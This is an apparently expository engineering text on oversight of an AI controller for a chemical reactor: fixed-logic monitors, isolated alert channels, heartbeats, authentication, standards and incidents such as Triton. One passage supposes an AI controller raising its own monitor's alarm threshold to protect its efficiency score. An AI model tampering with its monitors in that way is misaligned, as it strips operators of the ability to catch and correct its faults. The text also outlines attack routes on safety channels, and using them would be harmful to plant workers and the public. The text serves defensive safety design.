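Engineers can check simple, fixed logic completely. Leaving timing aside, the ten yes-or-no conditions in the table can combine in 1,024 ways, and a test program can try them all in seconds. Nobody can test every possible input to a neural network that takes in ten continuous measurements. Fixed logic is also less likely to share the AI controller's mistakes, because it wasn't trained on the same data.

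The simpler controller has very little information about the situation, so it often intervenes when it doesn't need to. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, 2026) describes a design meant to reduce this problem in self-driving cars. A verified LiDAR detector makes the car brake when the learned obstacle detector misses something. On its own, the LiDAR detector can't determine which lane an obstacle is in and also brakes for objects beside the road, so the design lets it use lane positions from the learned system.

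The researchers trace how faults spread to decide what information a backup for the learned obstacle detector can use. The backup can't use information that feeds the detector, because one fault could then disable both. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the fault spreads to the backup and a 10 percent chance that the detector's error reaches the car's planner. The chance of an unsafe result is then 1 percent, compared with zero in the original design. The researchers accept lane detection because it and obstacle detection don't depend on each other's output.

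In driving simulations with an obstacle in the next lane, the original design completed the route in 1 of 10 runs and the new one in 7 of 10, and neither hit anything. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned system running without protection crashed in all ten runs, while both protected designs stopped in time.

This improves usefulness, but the experiment assumed that lane detection was always correct. If it wrongly places an obstacle in the next lane, the car may only ease off the accelerator when it should brake. Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with faulty lane detection is already unsafe. Their definition of independence also allows both functions to use the same sensor data, so one bad input could cause errors in both. The equivalent in the reactor would be to let a learned estimate of the feed's reactivity raise the trip temperature. An error in the estimate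 could then prevent a necessary trip.

A more cautious design lets a learned detector add a trip but never block one. In a de-energise-to-trip circuit, engineers can wire the detector's contact in series with the fixed logic's contact, so that opening either one cuts the current and trips the reactor. If the detector misses a hazard or its software freezes, the fixed logic still works. If the fixed logic misses 1 hazard in 100, the detector misses half of all hazards, and their misses are independent, together they miss 1 in 200.

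Adding trips also adds false trips. Even GeCo's 1.3 percent false-alarm rate would mean about 75 alarms a day at the reactor's sampling rate. Shutdowns and restarts carry their own risks, and frequent false trips encourage operators to bypass the detector. Adding trips is safe only when the tripped state is always safe, which isn't true of a mine's ventilation fan.

For the reactor, the best compromise seems to be letting the learned detector trigger a switch to conventional control but not a trip. A false alarm then reduces efficiency somewhat, while a correct one still removes the faulty AI early. Even this would need a far lower false-alarm rate than GeCo's, or the AI would hardly ever be in control.

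AI can also help engineers design the logic. For example, neural networks can estimate a recoverable set, though Nesti and colleagues advise certifying such a network before using it in a safety monitor. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues propose that large general-purpose models draft specifications, which other tools then check. A Simplex layer with a verified controller would protect the equipment while it runs. This proposal is consistent with the joint guidance, which warns against letting language models make safety decisions. But it relies on the checking tools, which can't easily detect a hazard that the specification omits.

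### Standards and law on learned safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, classifies AI by how it relates to a safety function. Level A covers AI inside a safety-related system, and level B covers AI that engineers use only to develop one. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, and level D covers AI that can't affect it. The reactor's AI controller fits level C, because its mistakes affect how often the trip has to act. A learned detector that could trip the reactor would fall under level A.

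The report also puts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I, class II needs additional methods, and nobody has identified sufficient methods for class III. A large neural network would be hard to qualify for class I. The report offers guidance and sets no requirements.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 addresses AI in one table entry, which marks AI for fault correction as "not recommended" at the top three of its four safety integrity levels. These levels rank how dependable a safety function has to be. Designers can still use AI for fault correction at those levels, but they have to justify the decision. A third edition was still in draft in 2025, as was ISO/IEC TS 22440, a three-part follow-up to TR 5469 meant to add requirements, further guidance and worked examples. Designers should check whether final versions have since appeared.

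The EU's Machinery Regulation is binding and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machinery with such systems built in, where they ensure safety functions. An independent body, rather than the manufacturer, has to assess them. The wording clearly fits a detector that keeps learning in use, but it is less clear whether it fits a network whose weights the manufacturer has frozen.

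The regulation also bars the control systems of self-evolving or autonomous machinery from making the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it requires that people be able to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. The requirements that the 2026 amendment moved from the AI Act into the regulation will follow by August 2028.

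These rules would apply more readily to a robot or the reactor's stirrer than to the vessel, which EU law treats mainly as pressure equipment. They give machinery manufacturers a practical reason to use fixed logic for the trip. If the AI only optimises the process and has no part in any safety function, it doesn't need the independent assessment required for learned safety components.

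## Sending the alert over a separate channel

After the fixed logic triggers a reactor trip, the signal still has to reach the valves, possibly while an intruder controls the production network. CISA advises operators to plan for that situation as part of CI Fortify, an initiative it announced on 5 May 2026 to keep essential services running through a cyber conflict. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the initiative's planning assumption that telecoms, internet and vendor connections will be unreliable and that "threat actors will have some access to the OT [operational technology] network". CI Fortify is not binding, but the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) that it will be hard to ignore after an incident.

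On 28 July, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on isolating vital systems from all other networks. *CI Fortify* (2026), published by the Australian Signals Directorate, deals with whole control systems. Its advice on separation also applies to an alert channel, although it doesn't specifically cover AI controllers or trip alerts.

NIST's catalogue SP 800-53 includes a control on out-of-band channels, SC-37. Under the text in CSF Tools' *SC-37*, an organisation chooses the channels and specifies which information, components or devices to deliver through them. The discussion reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-37 Mappings* includes physically separate network paths, local access without a network and the US Postal Service among such channels. Its examples of what to send include login credentials and encryption keys, so an operator who wants the control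 to cover trip alerts has to specify those alerts. SC-37 is not in any of NIST's baselines, which are its recommended minimum sets of controls, or in the versions for operational technology.

According to the same discussion, a compromise of the ordinary channel will not affect the out-of-band one. This is true only if the two channels share nothing that would let an intruder or a fault affect both.

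### What has to be separate

The Australian Signals Directorate regards networks as physically separate only if they share no active equipment, such as switches, routers, repeaters or computers. It accepts separate fibres inside one cable. An excavator that hit the cable would cut both fibres, so operators who want to avoid a shutdown in that case need a second route.

The power supply needs the same separation. The directorate advises that non-critical networks should not be able to control backup supplies or generators. In the reactor, this protects the safe state as well as the alert. An intruder who could remotely switch off the backup supply to the coolant pump and stirrer could make the vessel overheat even after the alert arrived.

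The safety logic's clock can be an easily overlooked link to another network. Suppose the logic rejects any message with a timestamp more than three seconds old, and takes its time from a server on the office network. Moving that server's clock forward by a minute would make the logic reject every genuine message, and moving it back to yesterday afternoon might make it accept recordings of yesterday's messages. The logic should instead use numbered messages and measure the gaps between them with its own timer.

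A separately wired alert channel can still be compromised if the production network and the monitor share one directory of usernames and passwords, because an administrator's stolen password would work on both. The directorate lists shared directories among the dependencies that operators should remove, along with shared storage, backups and virtual machines that run on the same physical computer.

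A maintenance laptop can connect two networks that have no cable between them. An alert from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) passes on a manufacturer's rules for its safety controllers. Under these rules, programming terminals should be kept in locked cabinets and never connected to any network other than the safety network, and staff should scan every USB drive before using it there. This routine is tedious, and isolation may keep the computer that scans the drives from receiving updates.

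The last thing the two sides may share is the person who configures them. If one engineer misreads the reactor's limit as 210 °C and enters it in both the AI's constraints and the monitor, separate cables won't help. A different person should configure each side, working from the hazard analysis rather than the other side's settings.

### A separate virtual network on shared switches

For many plants, the cheapest option would be to give the alert its own virtual local area network (VLAN). The network switch labels each message with a VLAN number and forwards it only to ports assigned that number, so a computer on the production VLAN ordinarily can't send anything to the alert VLAN.

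If the alert channel and the production network are separate VLANs on the same switch, they still share its power supply, processor and administrator password. Anyone with that password can move a port from one VLAN to the other in a few seconds. If the switch restarts for an update, the alert channel goes down with the production network.

Heavy traffic on a shared switch can also delay or block heartbeats, the regular "all is well" signals. Suppose a fault makes the AI controller flood the network, leaving one megabyte of data ahead of a heartbeat on a link of 100 megabits a second. The heartbeat would wait 80 milliseconds. That delay would not matter in the reactor, but it could stop a robot with a limit of 30 milliseconds. Once the switch's memory is full, it starts to discard messages, possibly including heartbeats. Engineers can give heartbeats priority, but this protection depends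 on another setting on the shared switch.

The directorate calls such administrative controls "minimally effective" and accepts VLANs only until physical or cryptographic separation is in place. In the meantime, it advises engineers to set up each VLAN by hand, and only where it is needed, and to manage the switches only from the most trusted zone.

### How four designs respond to faults

The table assumes that engineers have set up each design so that losing the signal trips the equipment.

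| Design | Cut wire or lost signal | Delay | Forged message | Power loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally energised loop | Trips at once | Only the relay's release time, typically tens of milliseconds | There is no message to forge, but a wire across the contact blocks the trip | Trips at once |
| Relay contact into the safety controller | Trips on the controller's next program cycle | About one program cycle | As for the loop; an intruder in the monitor can also hold the contact closed | Trips |
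| Safety protocol over an untrusted network | Trips after the timeout | Trips if longer than the timeout | May succeed unless the messages carry authentication | Trips after the timeout |
| Radio or cellular link | Trips after the timeout, including when someone jams the signal | Trips if longer than the timeout, which is more likely than on a cable | Anyone in range can try, so authentication is essential | Trips after the timeout, even if the failure is at the phone company |

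### A normally energised loop

The simplest channel is a pair of wires. Current flows from a supply through a contact in the monitor and back to a relay beside the reactor. While it flows, the relay keeps the feed valve open and allows normal control of the coolant valve. The monitor trips the reactor by opening its contact, which releases the relay. Both valves then move to their safe positions. The pump and stirrer keep running on separate circuits.

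This applies de-energise-to-trip to a channel, and it has the same weakness. If the outgoing and returning wires touch, the current bypasses the monitor's contact and the relay never releases. A temporary wire that a technician fits during maintenance and forgets to remove can have the same effect. The remedy is to open the contact regularly and check that the relay releases.

A loop carries only one piece of information, but the reactor's monitor can trigger either a switch to conventional control or a trip. Engineers could run a separate loop for each. If a fire cut both loops, the reactor would trip, because the trip takes priority.

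Nobody can reprogram a pair of wires remotely. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, note that safety logic built from relays carries less risk of cyberattack. But relay logic is hard to change and awkward for complicated sequences, so large plants mostly use programmable safety controllers.

### A relay contact into the safety controller

Here the monitor's contact connects to an input of the safety controller, the computer at the centre of the safety instrumented system. The controller supplies a small voltage and checks whether it comes back. If the contact is open, a wire is broken or the monitor has no power, the voltage does not come back and the controller trips the reactor.

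The controller can then carry out the steps in the right order, feed first and coolant second, and record when the alert arrived. It can also ignore a contact that flickers for a few milliseconds.

The contact also limits the harm an intruder can do from a compromised monitor. If the monitor had a network connection to the safety controller, an intruder might be able to use it to attack the controller's software. With only a contact between them, the intruder can at worst trip the reactor needlessly or suppress an alert. If the intruder suppresses an alert, the controller's own 100 °C trip still works.

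A contact can weld shut, so designers often use a pair in which one opens as the other closes. If both are open or both are closed for more than a moment, the controller detects a fault and can trip.

For the reactor, this seems the best of the four designs. Its main drawback is that the trip now depends on a programmable controller.

### A safety protocol over an untrusted network

Sometimes the distance is too great or there are too many signals for dedicated wires. IEC 61784-3, an international standard for safety communication whose current edition is *Industrial communication networks* (IEC, 2024), allows safety messages to travel over an uncertified network. Engineers treat the network as a "black channel", which means they assume nothing about its inner workings and rely on checks at the two ends.

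OPC UA Safety, from the industry body OPC Foundation, is one such protocol. An exchange works roughly like this:

1. The safety controller sends the monitor a request with a new number.
2. The monitor replies with its status, the same number, its own identity and a checksum, a value computed from the rest of the message.
3. The controller recomputes the checksum and compares the number and identity with what it expects. It discards the reply if anything is wrong.
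4. If good replies stop or errors become too frequent, the controller uses a preset fail-safe value instead of the monitor's status. For the reactor, that value would mean "trip".

The OPC Foundation matches these checks to the eight communication errors in the IEC standard.

| Error | What might happen to the reactor's messages | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Interference changes "trip" to "healthy" | Checksum |
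| Unintended repetition | A switch sends an old "healthy" twice | Number, timeout |
| Incorrect sequence | Two messages arrive in reverse order | Number |
| Loss | A message disappears | Number, timeout |
| Unacceptable delay | "Trip" waits in a queue for a minute | Timeout |
| Insertion | An extra message appears from somewhere | Number |
| Masquerade | An ordinary message looks like a safety message | Number, identity, checksum |
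| Addressing | Another reactor's "healthy" arrives here | Identity |

A checksum can miss an error if the damaged message happens to produce a matching value. The OPC Foundation puts the probability of this at no more than 4 in 10 billion for each error. At one communication error an hour, that is at most one undetected error in about 285,000 years. This rate is within the typical network allowance that Control Global's *The Hidden Network* gives for the second-highest safety integrity level, which is one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

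These figures apply only to accidental errors. The checksum formula is public, so an attacker who changes a message can calculate a new checksum to match. The OPC Foundation states that the protocol contains no measures against malicious attacks and relies on security provided elsewhere. It also warns that running the protocol on an ordinary device does not make that device a safety device. For example, a monitor running on an office computer can still freeze, even if the messages it sends are correctly formed.

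The black channel may make a separate network unnecessary. If the reactor trips when messages stop arriving and nobody can forge them, an intruder on the production network can't suppress the alert for long. In principle, a plant could send authenticated alerts over the production network and still fail safe.

The separate channel still has two advantages. Ordinary network trouble doesn't shut down the plant, and the safety controller needs no connection to a network that intruders may have reached. The second advantage matters more, because an intruder who can communicate with the safety controller may be able to change its program. Correct messages would then no longer help.

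### Radio and cellular links

Radio suits mobile machines and remote sites where cable is impractical, but delay is the engineering problem. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018) describes handheld control panels that send a sign-of-life signal every 4 to 8 milliseconds. The machine makes an emergency stop if no signal arrives within the time allowed, which is typically under 30 milliseconds.

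Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*, measured safety messages over three types of network in an office with other Wi-Fi traffic. They recorded 10,000 cycles for each configuration. With the strongest security settings tested, the results were:

| Network | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wired Ethernet | 4 ms | 10 ms |
| Wi-Fi 6 | 5 ms | 77 ms |
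| Private 5G | 31 ms | 59 ms |

Beuster and colleagues prefer 5G for safety because its delays vary less than Wi-Fi's, so engineers can set a tighter timeout without causing spurious stops. The difference in the longest delays is fairly small, though. If each cycle took 50 milliseconds, the interval between their sensor's readings, a run lasted little more than eight minutes, which is too short to show what happens once a month. They haven't yet tested heavy network loads. The reactor could use either network, but the machine would stop constantly on this 5G network and occasionally on Wi-Fi if its limit were 30 milliseconds.

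An alert sent over a public cellular link depends on a carrier that the plant doesn't control. The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to treat any carrier's service as untrusted and potentially hostile, and to encrypt the traffic with a dedicated device instead of relying on encryption built into the control equipment. The carrier may still fail to deliver an encrypted message. CI Fortify assumes that telecoms will be unreliable in a conflict, so a power station that shuts down whenever it loses its cellular link could do so when people most need electricity. It is therefore better to use the link to notify staff of a shutdown than to trigger one.

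### Alerts and heartbeats

If a monitor sends a message only when it detects a fault, the channel may be silent for years, and people may not notice a broken cable until an alert fails to arrive. Even with a monthly test, the channel could be dead for up to a month before anyone notices.

With a heartbeat, the monitor sends "healthy" at regular intervals and the equipment trips if the messages stop. The monitor can still send "trip" immediately when it detects a fault, so the timeout matters only when the channel or the monitor has failed.

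Suppose the reactor's monitor sends a heartbeat every second and the safety controller trips after three seconds without one. If the channel fails, the trip comes two to three seconds later, depending on how recently the last heartbeat arrived. The vessel warms by 0.2 °C in three seconds without cooling.

The price is spurious trips. If the link loses a fraction p of the heartbeats at random, and n losses in a row cause a trip, the average time between spurious trips is roughly

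interval ÷ pⁿ

With one heartbeat a second and a timeout just over three seconds, so that the third has time to arrive, n is 3.

| Heartbeats lost | Three-second timeout | Five-second timeout |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 years | 32 million years |
| 1% | 12 days | 317 years |
| 5% | 2.2 hours | 37 days |

A link that loses only one heartbeat in a hundred would still shut the reactor down about 30 times a year. Extending the timeout by two seconds would, in theory, nearly eliminate these shutdowns, but it would reduce the temperature margin by 0.13 °C.

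The estimate of 32 million years is not credible because the formula assumes that each loss is independent, but real losses come in bursts, as when a vehicle blocks the signal or a switch restarts. A link that drops out for ten seconds twice a month causes 24 spurious trips a year with either timeout, however few single messages it loses. Engineers should measure how long outages last before they choose a timeout.

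The reactor can tolerate a longer timeout. If an intruder cut the channel and shut off the coolant at the same moment, a 30-second timeout would trip the reactor at 82 °C, whereas the cumulative test would not have raised the alarm until 87 °C. In the worst case, the intruder would cut the channel just before that alarm, and the reactor would trip at about 89 °C. A fast machine needs a shorter timeout and therefore a better link.

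The heartbeat also has to come from the comparison program itself, because a separate program may keep reporting "healthy" long after the comparison program has crashed. The reactor's monitor takes a reading every 15 seconds, so it should stop sending heartbeats if it hasn't completed a comparison on a new reading within, say, the last 20 seconds.

### One-way links and authentication

A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. In the usual design, one side has a light source, the other has a light detector, and no fibre runs back. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) recommends a one-way gateway for applications that need data from a safety system. Operators could see the reactor's safety readings on their ordinary screens, but nobody could use that connection to send commands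 to the safety system.

A diode from the monitor to the safety controller is less straightforward. OPC UA Safety needs a request and a reply, and PROFIsafe, a rival protocol described in PROFIBUS's *PROFIsafe the solution*, expects an acknowledgement. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly deployed diode can harm operations by dropping such handshakes. A plain heartbeat works over a diode because it needs no reply, but the monitor cannot confirm that its messages arrive. The relay contact is also one-way in practice and is much cheaper.

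A diode does nothing about false messages in the permitted direction. For those, the sender and receiver need authentication, usually with a secret key K that both hold. The sender calculates a short tag from the key and the message:

tag = MAC(K, number, identity, status)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver does the same calculation and discards the message if the tags differ. An attacker without the key has to guess the tag. A four-byte tag has about 4.3 billion possible values, so at one guess a second, a success would take 136 years on average. The calculation also includes a number, which prevents someone from recording a valid message and sending it again later.

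Both the "trip" and "healthy" messages need the tag. A forged "trip" stops the plant, but with a heartbeat, a forged "healthy" is more dangerous because it can hide a dead monitor or a cut cable.

Authentication adds little delay. In tests by Beuster and colleagues, adding authentication and encryption made no clear difference to the average delay on Ethernet or Wi-Fi, and added about 4 milliseconds on 5G. The extra bytes had a larger effect on the capacity of their small wireless sensor network, where each radio track could serve eight devices without safety features, four with them, and two when each message also carried an authentication tag.

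The team was testing the requirements of prEN 50742, a draft European standard for protecting machines' safety functions against corruption, which is meant to support the EU's Machinery Regulation. The standard requires no specific security measures at its lowest level, which applies, for example, where the system is isolated. This is another argument for sending the alert over a pair of wires.

### Who may change the channel, and who may use it

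The AI controller should have no write access to the monitor, the channel or the safety logic, because it could damage them even without bad intentions. A controller with permission to tune the plant might raise the monitor's threshold because alarms interrupt production and lower its efficiency score. A faulty retraining script might overwrite the monitor's model along with the controller's own.

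The ban has to cover indirect routes too. If the AI can change the switch settings, reset the clock or read the secret key, it can interfere with the alert without touching the monitor. The ban also has to cover any AI coding assistant on the workstation where engineers program the safety controller. Software permissions can be wrong or change suddenly, so the best protection is to have no connection. Many safety controllers also have a physical key switch that allows changes only in "program" mode. The FBI recommends showing an alarm on operators' screens whenever the switch is in that position and auditing the keys regularly.

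A disgruntled employee or a blackmailer could use a trip input to stop the plant, so the list of senders should be short. The reactor needs trip signals only from the monitor, the safety system's own sensors, and two hardwired buttons, one in the control room and one near the vessel. Each should have its own input, so that the record shows which one tripped the reactor. Any one should be able to trip the reactor alone. Requiring signals from two would reduce false trips, but one failed sender could then block a real trip.

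A security team at head office should telephone the control room instead of holding a remote trip command. The call might take a minute or two, but with a remote command, someone who stole a head office password could shut down every plant the company owns. The AI controller doesn't need a trip input either, because if its software detects a problem, it can stop sending commands, and conventional control takes over after 30 seconds.

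None of this stops someone with a pair of wire cutters from forcing a shutdown. The practical defences are locked cabinets and buried cable.

### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They got into the company's office network, then moved through the production network to a workstation used to program the safety controllers. From there they installed the Triton malware, which could change the controllers' programs.

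The controllers ran the same program on three processors and compared them. CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017) quotes the security firm FireEye as saying that the plant shut down safely when the code in the redundant processors failed a validation check. The FBI attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment alleging that the attack caused two automatic emergency shutdowns. The allegation has not been proved in court.

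The plant had separate safety controllers, but Jeffries and colleagues report that the owner had not properly segmented the safety network. The controllers had also allegedly been in "program" mode, according to Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*. Turning the key to "run" mode would have blocked the changes, and might have protected the plant better than another firewall.

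The fail-safe shutdown worked and probably prevented something much worse. But the plant was also lucky, because better-written malware might have passed the check. The cause also wasn't clear from the shutdown. The specialists who supported the safety system didn't recognise the attack at first, and the owner called in security experts only after repeated failures. The FBI dates the malware's use to June and August 2017, so the attackers may have had about two months between the first warning and their discovery.

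Disabling a safety system does no physical harm by itself. US government analysts quoted by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security pointed out that the process must also malfunction for harm to occur, and they expected a second piece of malware to cause that. In a plant under AI control, an ordinary mistake by the AI could cause the malfunction.

### Isolating a plant without tripping it

CI Fortify aims to keep a service running after operators disconnect it, whereas a heartbeat shuts equipment down when a connection disappears. The two can conflict. The July guidance gives an example for a fictitious electricity company, which isolates itself in five steps:

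1. Block remote workers' access to the control systems.
2. Block remote access from inside the company's own buildings.
3. Cut all connections between the control systems and other networks.
4. Cut the less important links to other control systems.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

If the reactor's monitor ran in a cloud service and sent its heartbeat over the internet, the third step would trip the reactor. The monitor, the channel and the safety logic have to be inside the boundary that remains after the fifth step. The AI controller can be outside that boundary. If the controller runs in the cloud, as Google's cooling system does, isolation cuts off its commands and conventional control takes over.

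The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to decide in advance what triggers each step, keep a paper copy of the plan, and periodically test the isolation of all vital systems together, because a partial test may miss a dependency. The reactor vessel should be empty for the first such test, because isolation would trip the reactor if the heartbeat unexpectedly relies on the office clock.

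## Applying one alert to a whole facility

An alert about the reactor's AI controller usually needs to reach only the reactor. Sending it to the whole site would stop machines that are working properly, some of which may be protecting people. A wider alert makes sense when other equipment shares a hazard, a utility or an AI model with the machine that has gone wrong.

A machine with no fault can still be part of a shared hazard. If the reactor leaks flammable vapour, a spark from a working robot across the hall could ignite it. The failure of a shared utility affects several machines at once. If one pump supplies cooling water to the reactor and a server room, both start to overheat when the pump stops.

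### One model running many machines

Suppose a company runs ten reactors with copies of one AI model. Coolant pumps mostly fail one at a time. If each pump fails on one day in a thousand, independently of the others, two particular pumps will fail on the same day about once in a million days. But a bad model update reaches all ten reactors together and can make them all diverge within minutes. Operators who can easily look after one reactor on conventional control may not be able to look after ten at once.

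Updating one reactor a few days before the others would catch a fault that shows up quickly, but not one that appears only in very cold weather. The first cold night may come to all ten reactors at once.

The timing of alarms can reveal a shared fault. If n machines each raise false alarms at an average rate λ, independently, then one machine's false alarm will follow another's within a time τ at a rate of roughly

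n·(n − 1)·λ²·τ

If ten reactors each give one false alarm every 30 days, two of them will independently give false alarms within ten minutes of each other about once in four years. Two alarms that close together therefore strongly suggest a common cause, though that cause could be a dip in the mains voltage or a bad batch of feed.

The best response is probably to switch every reactor that runs the suspect version to conventional control, and to trip only those whose own readings require it. To do this, the site needs an accurate list of the version each machine runs. Going back to the previous version is riskier because that version may contain the same fault.

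### The cause-and-effect matrix

Engineers use a cause-and-effect matrix to record what each item of equipment should do. Each row is a cause, such as an alert or a sensor reading, and each column is an item of equipment. The cell where they meet gives the action.

An example site has the reactor, a robot cell and a ventilation fan in one hall, plus a fire pump and a server room. One AI model controls the reactor, the fan's speed and the server room's cooling. A different model controls the robots, and the fire pump has no AI.

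| Cause | Reactor | Robot cell | Ventilation fan | Fire pump | Server room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad AI commands at the reactor only | Conventional control | Carry on | Carry on | Stand by | Carry on |
| Alarms on two machines with the shared model within ten minutes | Conventional control | Carry on | Fixed normal speed | Stand by | Conventional cooling control |
| Reactor trip | Feed shut, coolant fully open, stirrer running | Controlled stop | Full speed | Stand by | Carry on |
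| Flammable vapour in the hall | Trip | Controlled stop, then power off | Full speed | Stand by | Shut the outside air intake |
| Fire in the hall | Trip | Controlled stop, then power off | Stop | Start | Shut the outside air intake |
| Cooling water fails | Trip, with water from the raised tank | Controlled stop | Full speed | Stand by | Shut down most servers |

The robots stop whenever the reactor trips because people may have to walk past them to get out. In a vapour leak, the reactor's feed valve closes first, to limit how much can escape. The robots must then stop before the vapour reaches them. If the vapour takes 30 seconds to cross the hall and a controlled stop takes two seconds, the robots have time to stop without dropping anything. The fan, the stirrer and the coolant pump must keep running throughout.

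Two causes can occur together and call for opposite actions. Vapour requires the fan at full speed, but a fire requires it to stop. The designers have to choose in advance, and the safety controller then applies their choice as fixed logic:

fan stops = fire

fan at full speed = (reactor trip OR vapour) AND NOT fire

Giving fire priority means that vapour collects once the fan stops. Another site might choose differently, for example if its fan also clears smoke from an escape route. Six causes make 15 pairs, so engineers can check them all by hand. They can also test the finished system by triggering each cause and checking all 30 cells.

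The matrix gives no timing unless someone adds it, and timing can matter even when every action is right. An electric motor started directly from the supply may draw about six times its running current for a few seconds. If a 15 kW fan starts on the backup supply that feeds the coolant pump and stirrer, it could briefly draw as much current as 90 kW of ordinary load. A supply sized for 40 kW might cut out, and the reactor would lose its cooling. The fan needs either its own supply or a soft starter, which limits the surge. The fire pump should have its own diesel engine for the same reason.

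### Shutdown levels on platforms and process plants

A large plant can have hundreds of causes that trigger shutdown actions, so engineers group the actions into levels. On an offshore oil platform, the lowest level typically stops one unit, such as a compressor. A process shutdown stops production but leaves power and other utilities on. An emergency shutdown also closes the valves to wells and pipelines, and removes sources of ignition where gas may be present. The highest level is for when people prepare to abandon the platform, and it eventually turns off nearly everything except battery-powered lighting, alarms and communications. Each level normally triggers the ones below it.

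The 1988 Piper Alpha disaster in the North Sea, which killed 167 people, showed the danger of limiting a shutdown to one installation. The Claymore and Tartan platforms, which shared pipelines with Piper Alpha, kept producing after the first explosion, and oil from those pipelines fed the fire. An alert that automatically shut down the connected platforms might have limited the disaster, but a false alarm on any one platform could then have stopped all three.

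A wrong AI command should trigger only the lowest level unless there is evidence of a wider hazard, such as a gas detector reading or a second machine with the same fault.

### Fire-alarm relays

Fire alarms in ordinary buildings already control equipment that isn't part of the alarm system. When a detector finds smoke in an air duct, the alarm panel operates a relay that stops the fan, which would otherwise spread the smoke. When a detector finds smoke in a lift lobby, the panel recalls the lifts to a set floor, usually the one with the main exit, and they stay there with their doors open. If the smoke is on that floor, the panel sends them to a different one.

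A relay in the fan motor's own circuit stops the fan even if the AI controlling the ventilation orders it to run. If the relay only sends a stop request to the building's control computer, the fan stops only if that computer carries out the request, and the AI's next command might start it again.

### Earthquake early warning

Earthquake warnings reach trains, valves and factories from sensors that may be hundreds of kilometres away. An earthquake sends out a fast, fairly weak wave at about 6 kilometres a second and a more damaging one at about 3.5. Sensors near the source detect the fast wave, and a computer estimates the earthquake's size and sends the alert ahead of the damaging wave. The warning time is roughly

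distance ÷ 3.5 − time taken to issue the alert

If the alert takes eight seconds, a site 70 kilometres away gets 12 seconds' notice. Sites within 28 kilometres get none, although they probably shake hardest.

A train travelling at 300 km/h that brakes at 0.9 metres per second squared for twelve seconds would slow only to about 260 km/h. But it would lose about a quarter of its kinetic energy, which should make a derailment less severe.

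In the magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan in March 2011, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first public warning 8.6 seconds after its network detected the first wave. But its early estimates of the magnitude were too low, so the Tokyo region got no public warning. The railway's own coastal sensors started braking bullet trains about 70 seconds before the strongest shaking, and no train with passengers aboard derailed.

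In the United States, ShakeAlert covers California, Oregon and Washington. A test version gave Berkeley about five seconds' warning of the 2014 South Napa earthquake. Trains on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail network, slow down automatically after an alert, and water companies can use the alerts to close valves.

Both systems have raised false alerts. In August 2013, the Japanese agency forecast strong shaking across a large part of the country after a magnitude 2.3 earthquake coincided with noise from a seabed sensor. Trains stopped, although few people could have felt the earthquake. In December 2025, ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened.

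The best-known reported saving comes from a chip factory in Miyagi, Japan, that belonged to OKI. Two earthquakes in 2003 cost the company about $15 million and closed the factory for 17 and 13 days. OKI then spent about $600,000 on strengthening the factory and on a warning system that shut off hazardous chemicals and moved sensitive tools to safe positions. Later, two similar earthquakes cost the company about $200,000 and closed the factory for 4.5 and 3.5 days. It isn't possible to tell from these figures how much of the reduction came from the warning system, because the strengthening would have helped even without an alert.

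### Acting at once or checking first

A machine can act on an alert unconditionally or require local evidence first. BART's trains slow down on the alert alone, before anyone on board can feel the earthquake. Many household gas meters in Japan have their own motion sensor and shut off the gas only when they detect strong shaking. A false alert from elsewhere can't affect such a meter, but the meter also gets no advance warning.

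The choice depends on how much harm the delay would do. If p is the probability that an alert is real, H is the extra harm from waiting for local evidence, and C is the cost of acting needlessly, a machine should act at once when

p·H > (1 − p)·C

Suppose one alert in ten is real. Stopping the robot cell needlessly costs $500, and waiting for local evidence during a real emergency costs $20,000 on average. Stopping at once is better, because the expected cost per alert is $450 (nine-tenths of $500), compared with $2,000 (a tenth of $20,000) for waiting. For the reactor, a needless trip might cost $50,000. If waiting during a real emergency costs only $10,000, because the vessel heats slowly and has its own trip at 100 °C, checking first is better. Injuries are hard to express in money, so in practice engineers often choose the cautious option even when its calculated cost is well above the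 alternative's.

The local check can fail as well. If the sensor that should confirm the alert has stopped working, the machine should treat the alert as real. Otherwise one broken sensor would block every future alert without anyone noticing.

### The data centres that left the grid in Virginia

Local checks don't stop machines from all acting at once if they use the same rule. On 10 July 2024, data centres in northern Virginia cut their demand on the grid by about 1,500 MW without any central alert. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's main power grids, reconstructed the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025.

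At about 7 p.m., a device that protects a 230,000-volt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. As designed, the grid's protection disconnected the line within a fraction of a second, then automatically reconnected it several times because many faults are brief. This fault was permanent, so each reconnection caused another short circuit. Voltage in the area fell six times, each time to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

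| Voltage dip | Seconds after the first | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 ms |
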